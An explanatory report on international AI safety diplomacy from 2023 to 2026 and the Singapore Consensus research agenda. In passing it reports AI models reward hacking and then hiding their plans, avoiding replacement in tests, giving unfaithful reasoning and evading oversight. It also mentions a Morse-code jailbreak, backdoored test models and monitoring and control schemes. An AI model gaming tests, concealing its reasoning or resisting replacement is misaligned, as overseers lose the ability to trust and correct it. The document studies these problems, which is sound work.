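# Scientists' consensus statements on AI safety research priorities, 2025–2026

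## How governments built an international AI safety agenda and what they dropped in 2025

A scientific consensus statement is a text that experts jointly draft or sign to record what they agree on. In 2025 and 2026, researchers from countries that compete over artificial intelligence (AI), including China and the United States, issued several such statements on how to make AI safe. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities lists research problems that participants agreed on at a conference in Singapore in April 2025 and revised after a second conference in May 2026. Other statements came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of senior Chinese and Western AI scientists that began in 2023. By the first Singapore conference, some governments, above all the American one, were backing away from an international safety agenda that they had helped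 to write a year or two earlier.

Scientists' consensus statements have no legal force, so no government or company has to act on them. A treaty legally binds the states that ratify it. A summit declaration is weaker because heads of government or ministers only announce what they intend to do, and their successors can abandon those plans without legal consequences. An evidence review summarises what research has found and where findings conflict, often without giving advice. Scientists who sign a consensus statement usually speak for themselves and not for their states, so they can agree on things their governments would not and recommend whatever they like.

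A few terms recur in all of these texts. General-purpose AI can do a wide range of tasks, or can be adapted to do them, like the models behind chatbots. Technical AI safety research aims to make AI systems trustworthy, reliable and secure, and is distinct from policy research. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. A red line is a behaviour or use of AI that signatories say nobody may ever allow. A risk threshold is a measured level of risk at which a developer or government must take a stated action, so it depends on someone being able to measure the risk.

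### What governments had agreed by the end of 2024

The agenda began at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. New Zealand joined a year later. The signatories worried most about "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models, and some narrower systems, that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. They expected substantial risks from intentional misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which researchers call loss of control. They singled out risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic".

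The governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies, which could differ from country to country. They also resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety", but set no budget, deadline or penalty for any of these commitments.

The Bletchley summit had two lasting results. Britain launched what a minister described to the UK Parliament as the world's first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks. The United States announced its own at the same time, as TIME reported, and other countries followed. Britain also commissioned a review of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field. A panel with members from 30 countries, the European Union and the United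 Nations oversaw an interim edition, which came out shortly before the next summit.

The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, followed in early 2025. About 100 experts worked on it, and it makes no policy recommendations, according to the UK government's page for the report. The lack of recommendations probably made it easier for so many governments to nominate people to the panel. It also means that ministers can learn about the evidence from the Report, but not what its writers think should be done about it.

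Governments became more specific at the second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They named capabilities that could pose severe risks without proper safeguards. For example, a model might give meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight by deceiving people or by copying and adapting itself. The ministers wanted proposals ready for discussion before the following summit, in France.

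The ministers agreed to look for the point at which an AI risk becomes severe, but they did not forbid anything. Computer Weekly's headline, *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*, was stronger than their text. Separately, sixteen companies, including American and Chinese firms, promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their own models.

In Seoul, a smaller group of ten countries and the European Union set out to link their safety institutes. In the UK government's cautiously worded *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), their leaders said that cooperation "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring incidents, and building tests jointly.

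Six months later the plan became an organisation. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes met for the first time in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They chose four priorities, which NIST's *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* sets out: safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and the sharing of information with more of the world. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency that houses the US institute.)

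The network's early work was small in scale and not closely related to the catastrophic risks that the governments had described at Bletchley. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint trial on one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general academic knowledge, its tendency to make up facts, and its performance in several languages. The main lesson was that small differences in how testers ran a test could change the result. This makes any shared risk threshold hard to apply, since two institutes that test the same model differently may disagree on whether it has crossed the threshold.

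The members also announced more than $11 million from governments and foundations in response to a joint research agenda, but that agenda dealt with synthetic content, such as faked images and AI-generated fraud. The total appears to include only the first year of South Korea's four-year, $7.2 million commitment. It also includes $3.8 million of American aid money for a wider programme that included research on synthetic content.

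China's role had already shrunk before the change of government in Washington. Chinese officials signed at Bletchley and joined the discussions in Seoul, but China is not listed as a signatory of the Seoul ministerial statement and was not a founding member of the network.

| Text or body | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
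| Seoul Statement of Intent on the institutes, May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Not a signatory |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Attended, not a signatory |
| Network of safety institutes, November 2024 | Founding member and chair | Founding member | Not a founding member |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |

Bletchley is the only row in which all three countries signed.

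### Paris, February 2025

France renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit, and the new title fit the closing statement, which was mostly about access to AI, ethics and sustainability. The signatories also wanted AI to be safe, secure and trustworthy, but the priorities listed in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* do not include the risk thresholds that ministers had promised to discuss by then. About 60 countries signed the statement, but the United Kingdom and the United States did not.

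Britain and the United States seem to have had nearly opposite reasons for not signing the Paris declaration. The British government told the BBC that it agreed with much of the text, but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the harder questions of national security. Five months later, Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister answering a House of Lords question, gave the same explanation almost word for word and added that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade association, welcomed the refusal, partly because it left open the chance of working closely with the Americans. Downing Street denied that it had followed Washington's lead.

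The American government declined to set out its reasons, the Law Gazette noted, so the best guide to them is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit on 11 February. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he began. He had come to talk about "AI opportunity" (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", a line that heads The Spectator's transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. But he also said that not all concerns about safety "go out the window", according to *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), an approving commentary.

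The missing signatures are weak evidence of how governments viewed safety research, because Britain complained that the text had too little on security, and a government could have signed it without promising any work on loss of control. Vance's speech is much stronger evidence of a change in American priorities.

### New names and new remits

On 14 February, three days after Vance spoke, the British technology secretary Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* describes the institute's focus as serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and said the institute would not focus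 on bias or freedom of speech. He promised the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, its chair, said security had been the focus from the start.

Both men had an interest in presenting the change as small, but a letter Kyle sent to a parliamentary committee ten days later supports them on the most important point, that loss of control stayed within the British remit although the press release had not listed it. Kyle (2025) explained that other parts of his department were already dealing with bias. He then cited Bengio's report for the possibility that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and wrote that the country could not ignore such risks.

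The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The centre would stay inside NIST, make voluntary agreements with companies and test their models for "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

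Much of that continued what the institute had been doing. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours such testing, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in MacKenzie's post *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. But Lutnick also gave CAISI duties that fit poorly with the purpose of the 2024 network. Its staff were to assess the AI systems of "adversaries", including for hidden backdoors, and track international competition. They were also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help secure American dominance of international standards.

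Lutnick's list does not include models that evade human oversight, a concern American ministers had endorsed in Seoul a year earlier. The reason may be the word "demonstrable", since loss of control was still largely a forecast in mid-2025. The centre's staff may still have studied the problem, but it was no longer part of their published instructions.

### What lapsed and what carried on

The network of institutes survived, and the United States stayed in it. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, its members dropped "safety" from the name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members then published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests of AI models,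 which NIST issued on the American side as *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Britain's AI Security Institute described this as a new focus on the science that underpins evaluation in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which looked ahead to the New Delhi summit of February 2026. This work is useful, and the 2024 trial had shown the need for it, but it is narrower than the safety research that was one of the four founding priorities.

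The International AI Safety Report also continued, with its name unchanged, and its second full edition appeared in February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) traces its mandate to the nations that met at Bletchley. Twenty-nine countries nominated members of its advisory panel, and the experts kept full discretion over the content.

The parts of the agenda that governments dropped in 2025 were mostly political. The American and British governments stopped signing the main summit declaration, and Washington stopped presenting shared safety rules as a goal. Both countries continued their technical work on weapons and cyber-attacks. But American and Chinese experts could not use either surviving international body to agree on which safety problems to research together or what limits to ask for, because the network had started without China and the Report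 makes no recommendations.

Scientists tried to do some of this themselves, and the question is whether their statements changed what researchers work on or what companies and governments do. The most hopeful view is that rival countries and companies can agree on shared research even while they compete, because some safety results benefit everyone who has them. Other scientists think a research agenda is not enough and that they must also press governments to limit the most dangerous systems. Sceptics expect such statements to achieve little, because the signatories cannot commit the necessary money or make governments act.

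## The 2025 Singapore Consensus: how it was written and what it asks researchers to do

The Singapore Consensus is the main text behind the hopeful view that rivals can agree on shared research even where their governments do not agree on rules. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped plan and write it, made this case to Euronews when it came out, saying that the Paris summit "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety" (Davies, 2025, *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*). Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing and another of the planners, called the text a promising sign "in an era of geopolitical fragmentation".

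Tegmark also claimed that governments and technology companies had reached a consensus, which the text does not support. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) says that contributors gave their views "in their individual capacities" and not for their employers. It better supports the narrower claim that, within three months of the Paris summit, more than 100 people from 11 countries, including China and the United States, had worked on a single list of research problems.

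### How a draft became a consensus

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency for digital technology and media, organised the conference with the digital ministry's support, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*. It lasted one day, 26 April 2025. A large machine-learning conference brought some 8,500 people to Singapore at about the same time, which probably made it easier to gather researchers from so many places. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, Teo (2025) told the participants they had come "to co-create a roadmap for global AI safety research".

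They started from a consultation draft that a planning committee of eight had prepared. Its members were Dawn Song and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua; Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of Mila, a research institute in Quebec; Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore; and Tegmark. They collected research proposals from the International AI Safety Report and from other recent agendas and surveys. Song and colleagues name thirteen of these. Britain's AI Security Institute and NIST wrote two of them, and the companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote three. Most of the rest were academic papers.

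The committee sent its draft to everyone attending the conference. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the drafters revised the text over several rounds, trying to record points of "broad consensus". Tegmark, two IMDA officials, and the researchers Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann coordinated the writing. Casper and Mindermann had also worked on the International AI Safety Report. The finished text came out on 8 May, and a version went up in June on arXiv, a public archive of research papers.

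The consensus appeared only twelve days after the conference, so the committee's draft had probably settled most of its structure in advance. Song and colleagues mention no vote and no rule for deciding when agreement was broad enough, but they write that they tried to be "inclusive" of the research topics people suggested. This makes agreement easier to reach than asking people to choose between topics, because a participant who doubts that a method will work can still accept that someone should study it. In the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the organisers similarly state that they wanted research areas "broadly agreed to be valuable" and a text that demonstrated substantial consensus on them. A topic's place on the list therefore means that the contributors broadly thought it worth studying, but it is little evidence of how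 many expect it to succeed.

The organisers also meant the text to reach governments. On 28 May, ministers and senior officials from 18 countries and international organisations discussed the science of AI safety behind closed doors in Singapore (Teo, 2025, *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable*). In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, published on the OECD's website, IMDA representatives called the Consensus a "living document" that would change with the technology. They hoped it would also give smaller countries, such as those in Southeast Asia, a common language for working together on AI research and regulation.

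### Scope and definitions

The Singapore Consensus covers only technical research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", and leaves out research on AI policy. It focuses on general-purpose AI, including agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight.

The Singapore Consensus excludes policy, even though Teo, in her speech, asked participants to discuss how to turn safety research into "real, effective policy". Leaving policy out probably made agreement much easier. An American and a Chinese scientist can both accept that tests for dangerous capabilities are unreliable without taking a position on export controls, or on who should regulate whom. Song and colleagues acknowledge that technical solutions are necessary for the overall safety of AI but not sufficient.

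Terminology was a problem too, because researchers use the same words in incompatible ways. "Alignment", for example, often means making an AI's goals and values match those of its creators. Scientists still do not know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so in practice much alignment research just tries to make AI behave as intended. The drafters borrowed four terms from systems engineering and explained how they would use them, without trying to settle such arguments. The table applies all four to the example of a company worried that its new model might help a novice make a biological weapon.

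| Term | Meaning in the Singapore Consensus | In the biology case |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A specific definition of the behaviour that people want from the system | Which biology questions should the model answer, and which should it refuse? |
| Validation | Making sure that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society | Does that boundary keep out dangerous help without getting in the way of medical research? |
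| Verification | Giving reasons or guarantees, in words or numbers, that the system meets its specification | Does the model really refuse, even when someone tries to trick it? |
| Assurance | The broader process of determining whether the system performs as intended | Taking all the evidence together, can the company rely on the model to behave this way? |

Song and colleagues repeat the two questions engineers use to distinguish validation ("did I build the right system?") from verification ("did I build the system right?"). A model that refuses every question about viruses might pass verification and still fail validation, because doctors could not use it.

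The agenda follows the principle of defence in depth, which means using several independent layers of protection so that one failure does not cause harm. Risk assessment tells people how dangerous a system is, development makes it safer while they are building it, and control deals with what it does afterwards. The borders between these areas depend on what one counts as the system. Take an external filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. If the system is the language model alone, the filter is a form of control over it, but if the system includes the filter, then building the filter is part of development. (The area numbers in the drafters' own caption on this point do not match the order of their chapters, but this seems to be what they mean.)

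### Risk assessment

Assessing a risk means working out how severe a harm could be and how likely it is. The company in the example could then compare the answer with a risk threshold and decide whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back.

An uplift study is the most direct way to measure how much extra help a model gives people. Researchers give the same task to people with and without the model and compare how far each group gets. The extra help is a better guide to danger than the amount of biology the model contains, since a novice could find a lot of that biology in a library. Song and colleagues say that some AI companies have already tested whether their models help people plan biological attacks. They also suggest that field tests of AI could work like clinical trials, starting with small controlled experiments and gradually moving into real life. Nobody can responsibly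 run a real-life test with biological weapons, so researchers have to substitute safer tasks and judge how far the results apply to a real attempt.

That judgement is a problem for metrology, the science of measurement, which researchers had only recently begun to apply to AI risks. Song and colleagues list three ways in which current tests often fall short:

- Internal validity: a model may score well because of some quirk of the test and not because it has the ability in question.
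- External validity: results from the test may not carry over to the real world.
- Construct validity: a test for something abstract, such as deception or a tendency to seek power, may really be measuring something else.

Tests of the "values" of AI systems have given very different results after simple changes to the experiment's design. The government institutes' joint trial of Llama 3.1 in 2024 had a similar problem. Insurers' methods would help only partly, because they work well for risks that can be expressed in money but less well for harms that arise when several risks interact. Until measurement improves, anyone who sets a threshold has to leave a large safety margin.

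An even more basic difficulty is that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, because testers may not have asked in the right way. After one model was released, researchers found that it consistently gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code. Song and colleagues conclude that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". They want better methods for drawing out hidden abilities, and efficient ways to infer that a rare or suppressed ability exists when testers cannot produce it in the laboratory. In the biology case, a reassuring uplift study is therefore weaker evidence than an alarming one.

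The company might also want, or have to accept, an outside audit. Auditors need enough access to test the model thoroughly, but the company wants to protect its intellectual property and prevent theft of the model. Ideally, the auditor could not see the model's parameters, and the company could not see which tests the auditor ran, so it could not prepare the model for them. Song and colleagues think this is technically possible, but researchers still have to work out how much access each kind of test requires, and engineers have to build the infrastructure.

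Some of the research in this area concerns organisations and forecasts more than models. An alarming result from an uplift study is useless if it never reaches the managers who decide about the release, so assessors should examine a company's procedures, including how well they withstand human error and malicious insiders. Harms that have not happened yet leave no record to study, and here the Singapore Consensus borrows the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report. If governments and companies act early, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for clear evidence, it may be too late. Nuclear and aviation engineers face a similar problem and use scenario planning, structured expert judgement and diagrams that trace how one failure leads to another. AI risk assessors do not yet use these methods widely.

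The Singapore Consensus also describes some of this work, such as carefully defined risk thresholds, as an area of mutual interest, where even competitors gain from sharing.

### How the text handles disagreement over loss of control

Assessing loss of control is a separate item on the list, and the one on which consensus is weakest. Song and colleagues include both cases in which people gradually hand control over to AI systems and cases in which the systems actively undermine human control to pursue their own goals. To estimate the risk, researchers would need to know whether a system has abilities such as evading oversight, persuading people, acquiring money and computing power, or carrying out cyber-attacks. They would also need to know its propensities, meaning how often and why it uses such abilities against its developers' wishes.

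There was little dispute about the systems of early 2025. Song and colleagues judged that evidence of these abilities was growing but that the abilities were still insufficient for a loss of control, although some systems had used them in certain test scenarios, for example to avoid being replaced. The Singapore Consensus quotes the International AI Safety Report, which found that experts disagreed about the next several years. Some thought loss of control was implausible in that period, some thought it was likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but wanted to take it seriously because the consequences could be so severe.

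The Consensus treats the disagreement between these groups as a reason for research instead of seeking a middle position. It argues that better methods might produce evidence that would bring experts closer together. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary and someone who expects it soon can both support an effort to measure it. This is a sensible way to write a shared agenda, but it means the Consensus cannot advise governments on how worried to be.

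Song and colleagues present the debate less even-handedly than the principle suggests. To illustrate the diversity of opinion, they cite a statement by AI researchers and company heads that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but they name no sceptic. Their example of promising work is a programme from an MIT group, which includes Tegmark, to calculate how reliable oversight would be if weaker AI systems supervised stronger ones. They recommend doing the same for each of the leading control strategies, so that people could debate estimated probabilities of success.

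### Development

The second area covers building a system, from deciding how it should behave to checking that it does. In the biology case, even writing the specification is hard. Some laboratory protocols are useful for both harmless and harmful experiments, so a model that refuses to discuss them will also fail honest researchers. A user can split a dangerous project into steps that each look innocent, and a model that judges each request separately may help with all of them. Setting the right limits takes a detailed understanding of how people might misuse AI, and their methods keep changing.

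A developer can also know exactly what it wants and still get a system that does something else. Training needs some kind of score, and a system may learn to raise the score without doing what the developer meant, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a chatbot trained to give answers that users approve of may learn to pander to their opinions. In one documented case, a model found weaknesses in how its programming work was marked, wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning, and produced code that passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to stop making such plans, the model learned to hide them.

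Song and colleagues want researchers to attack the specification itself, not only the finished system, so that such loopholes are found before training. They also point to "assistance games", an approach Russell helped develop, in which an AI system starts out uncertain about what the user wants and has to infer it. They call disagreement between people about how AI should behave a "fundamentally unsolvable problem" and suggest looking at how human institutions handle it, for example by voting.

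Once the company has a specification, it has to design a model that meets it, and there are several points at which it could act:

- Training data. It could remove dangerous biology from the text on which it trains the model. But the datasets are enormous and in many languages, filters make mistakes, and researchers have found that harmful material in the data sometimes makes the resulting system safer and sometimes less safe.
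- Adversarial training. It could train the model on inputs that people have designed to make it fail. Song and colleagues call this the principal technique for making models robust against deliberate attacks, but users still routinely get round the safeguards of modern systems with "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers.
- Unlearning. It could try to take the dangerous knowledge out of a model after training, or actively teach the model false information about dangerous topics.

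All of this becomes much harder if the company publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. An attacker can then alter the model itself instead of searching for a prompt that gets around its safeguards. The best techniques for resisting such tampering were "very limited in their effectiveness" in 2025, and a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data could often undo them. Keeping the parameters secret gives only partial protection, because a rival or a criminal may be able to train another model to imitate the original's answers. Nobody had a way to prevent this at scale without making the original model noticeably worse.

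The drafters also include more radical designs. They argue that the systems hardest to control combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence, so developers could make a system safer by leaving one out. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is highly intelligent in one narrow field but has neither autonomy nor generality, and is easy to control. In the biology case, a company could offer a capable general assistant with the risky biology knowledge removed, if unlearning worked well enough.

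Other researchers hope to build systems that are mathematically guaranteed to meet their specification, or at least to meet it with a guaranteed probability. They might translate what a model has learned into computer code that they can check formally, or assemble a large system from small parts they have already verified. This is attractive because engineers already calculate risk limits for jet engines and nuclear reactors. But the guarantee holds only if its assumptions do, and Song and colleagues concede that nobody can yet give strong assurances of this kind about the behaviour of the most advanced models. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark co-wrote the paper they cite for this programme, so the programme's place in the text may partly reflect who sat on the committee.

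Verification then has to show that the safeguards work. For the biology model, testers would try to make it fail by prompting it, by going through the programming interface the company offers its customers, and, if they have access, by changing its parameters. They cannot try everything. Models that behave well alone can also fail when they interact. For example, a self-driving car that is safe among human drivers may not be safe among other self-driving cars.

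Interpretability research could give a different kind of evidence, because it tries to work out what is happening inside a model. It might one day help confirm that a company has removed dangerous knowledge from a model rather than hidden it. The Singapore Consensus says researchers still need interpretability methods that work on large models and find flaws better than ordinary outside testing does. Reading a model's written reasoning is simpler but unreliable. In some experiments, models presented a logical argument for an answer they had taken from a hint, such as the correct option always being "B".

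Researchers can also test a safety method by building a model with a known flaw, for example one that behaves badly only when its input contains a secret trigger, and checking whether the method detects the flaw. Medical researchers do something similar when they try treatments on mice in which they have induced a disease. Song and colleagues cite a survey that found too little research of this type in AI.

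### Control

The third area covers noticing when something goes wrong with a system after it is built, and intervening. The methods range from everyday security measures to ideas for systems that do not exist yet.

The company in the example could monitor accounts for signs that a user is working towards a weapon, but a careful attacker will disguise the questions or spread them over several accounts. Monitoring could also lead the company to block the wrong people, since a safety researcher testing the model may send exactly the same questions as a criminal. Song and colleagues therefore ask for methods that identify risky behaviour with few false alarms. The company could also run the model's answers through a second program that holds back the dangerous ones, although it would have to keep this filter accurate without making the service too slow or expensive.

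If monitoring reveals a problem, someone has to be able to stop the system. Building an off-switch can be difficult because a system may run in many places at once, and one that is driving a car has to hand over control before it stops. Controls built into computer chips could block unauthorised work. Song and colleagues think these controls might also help countries check that others are keeping to an international agreement, but engineers still have to design them and fit them into existing data centres.

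None of these measures assumes that the AI system is working against them. For very capable future systems that might do so, the Singapore Consensus describes research on "scalable oversight", which tries to let weaker overseers supervise stronger systems. In one version, two capable systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a less capable judge. The Consensus warns that this might not work for systems far beyond human ability. Another proposal, Bengio's "Scientist AI", would use an AI with no goals of its own to estimate whether an agent's next action is likely to break a safety rule, and block the action if so. All such schemes may be limited by Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics that a controller generally needs at least as much complexity as the thing it controls. Human overseers are also slow and lose concentration.

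Control also extends beyond the individual system to what the drafters call the AI ecosystem. They want better ways to:

- trace where a model came from, including after someone has modified it
- mark AI-generated images, sound and text
- confirm the identity of AI agents that use online services
- keep logs that investigators can examine after an incident

People can tamper with many of these markers. Song and colleagues compare them with fingerprints, which help the police even though criminals can avoid leaving them. Such methods matter most for open-weight models. If the company in the example had published its model, a weapon-maker could run a copy on a private computer, and the company couldn't suspend the user's account or filter the model's answers.

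The last item is societal resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from AI misuse and failures that were not prevented. If a novice did get useful help from the model, the harm would depend on things like biological security and how quickly the authorities responded. The 2025 text has only one paragraph on this, which calls for research on strengthening economic, biological and information security and on rapid coordination after an incident, but offers no specific measures for biology. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) partly fills this gap by proposing to screen commercial orders for synthetic DNA worldwide, which could stop a would-be attacker even if every safeguard on the model had failed.

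## Why rival countries might share safety research

Screening DNA orders works best if every country with suppliers takes part, because otherwise an attacker can order from a country that does not screen. That would require cooperation between countries that distrust each other. The Singapore Consensus argues that they might cooperate because some safety knowledge gives its owner little advantage over competitors and makes everyone safer once they all have it. It calls this an area of mutual interest, which Song and colleagues (2025) define as research and information that developers would benefit from making widely available.

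The 2026 definition requires less. Bengio and colleagues describe things developers can collaborate on with "minimal downside risks", with an exception for sensitive intellectual property. A company could accept this definition without expecting to gain anything from sharing.

Both editions compare AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on aviation safety information and standards. The drafters cite no source for this and do not specify what the two companies share. The comparison still makes sense because a crash can put passengers off flying, whoever built the aircraft, and knowing why a part failed does little to help a rival sell planes. Bengio and colleagues expect something similar with AI, since misuse in one country can harm another and a few notorious incidents could turn people against the technology everywhere.

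The comparison fits companies better than countries. The United States and China compete for military power as well as sales, and a technique that makes a commercial AI system more dependable might also make a weapon more dependable.

The 2026 edition also cites *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), which draws on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to examine whether the idea of a public good helps with advanced AI. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. A published method for detecting deception in AI models would fit this description well. But each country can wait for others to pay for a public good, so a government may not have enough reason to fund a piece of safety research even if every government would benefit from it.

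### What rivals could work on together

The Consensus takes most of its argument from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., April 2025), which the 2026 edition misdates to 2005 in its main text. The paper examines which kinds of safety research a country could share with a rival at an acceptable risk. Two of its 22 authors, Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann, also helped write the Singapore Consensus, so the paper is not independent support for it. None of the authors lists a Chinese affiliation.

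Bucknall and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean both coordination and collaboration. Countries coordinate when they pursue a common goal separately, as the ministers who signed the Seoul statement promised to do. They collaborate when they do the work together, as the American and British safety institutes did when they tested OpenAI's o1 model. Coordination usually requires much less access to the other side's systems.

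Rivals have several reasons to cooperate on strategic technology. Some dangers, such as international crime, are ones no country can manage alone. A country may also want its rival's weapons to be safer or accidental escalation to be less likely. Sometimes rivals cooperate just to share costs, as with the International Space Station.

Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, and that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. Most of those papers have no foreign co-author. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, research contacts survived a political freeze partly because of dense personal networks. The two governments have cooperated much less. They held a dialogue on AI in Geneva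 in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

To judge which research is suitable, Bucknall and colleagues considered four ways in which cooperation could backfire:

- It could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere.
- It could help a rival catch up with the leading country.
- It could expose other national secrets. For example, researchers who estimate the damage an AI-assisted cyber-attack could do may need to know a lot about their country's digital infrastructure.
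- It could give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then applied these risks to four areas in which cooperation had already begun or had prominent supporters.

| Area | Example | Why sharing might be safe | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model | The work mostly checks claims that someone has already made | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and security, or a partner could build in a way to cheat |
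| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Experts write down what all sides already know | Governments could bend the rules to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing cluster for safety research | Some of it, such as general testing software, reveals little | A partner could use the computers to develop harmful systems |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyber-attacks | Tests measure abilities and do not directly improve them | Testers may have to reveal secrets or methods that make models more capable |

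Bucknall and colleagues use "verification" more broadly than the Singapore Consensus does, because they also include ways to check whether countries are keeping an international agreement.

They concluded that verification mechanisms and protocols are the less challenging areas for cooperation, but did not advise countries to avoid the other two. They reached this judgement by reasoning through each risk with examples, without running an experiment, and left the benefits of cooperation in each area to future research. A topic could therefore do well in their analysis because cooperating on it is harmless, even if it would do little to make AI safer.

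Two papers, one by Song and colleagues and one by Bengio and colleagues, cite Bucknall and colleagues when they name "certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards, and risk evaluations" as promising areas for cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the first two but found evaluations harder. The word "certain" may limit the claim to some evaluations, and rivals could safely compare tests for false or biased answers. However, the tests that matter most for catastrophic risks are about weapons and cyber-attacks, and Bengio and colleagues also count better evaluations of dangerous capabilities as a shared global interest. Whether rivals could safely cooperate on those depends on how much of an evaluation a country has to reveal.

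### Sharing a warning without the method

Risk thresholds are the first area of mutual interest that the Singapore Consensus names, and they are probably the easiest thing to share. If a company announces that it will hold back any model that gives a novice substantial help with making a dangerous virus, competitors learn when the company would stop, but not how to build such a model. They may also find it easier to adopt the same threshold, because then no company loses customers by being the only one to stop.

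A very detailed threshold might still reveal to an attacker which step in making a weapon is the hardest. Test results also depend on how testers run the test, so countries that agree on thresholds soon face the more sensitive question of how each side tests its models.

Findings of dangerous capability are harder to share because of elicitation techniques, which testers use to get the best possible performance out of a model. A technique that brings out a dangerous ability can also improve a model's ordinary work. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Testers still find it useful, and some developers now build it into their products.

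A laboratory that explains exactly how it got a model to solve difficult virology problems might help a rival build a better virology model. It could instead report that one of its models crossed an agreed threshold when testers removed the safeguards. Other developers could then test their own models and strengthen their safeguards before release. They would learn that the ability exists, but much less about how to produce it.

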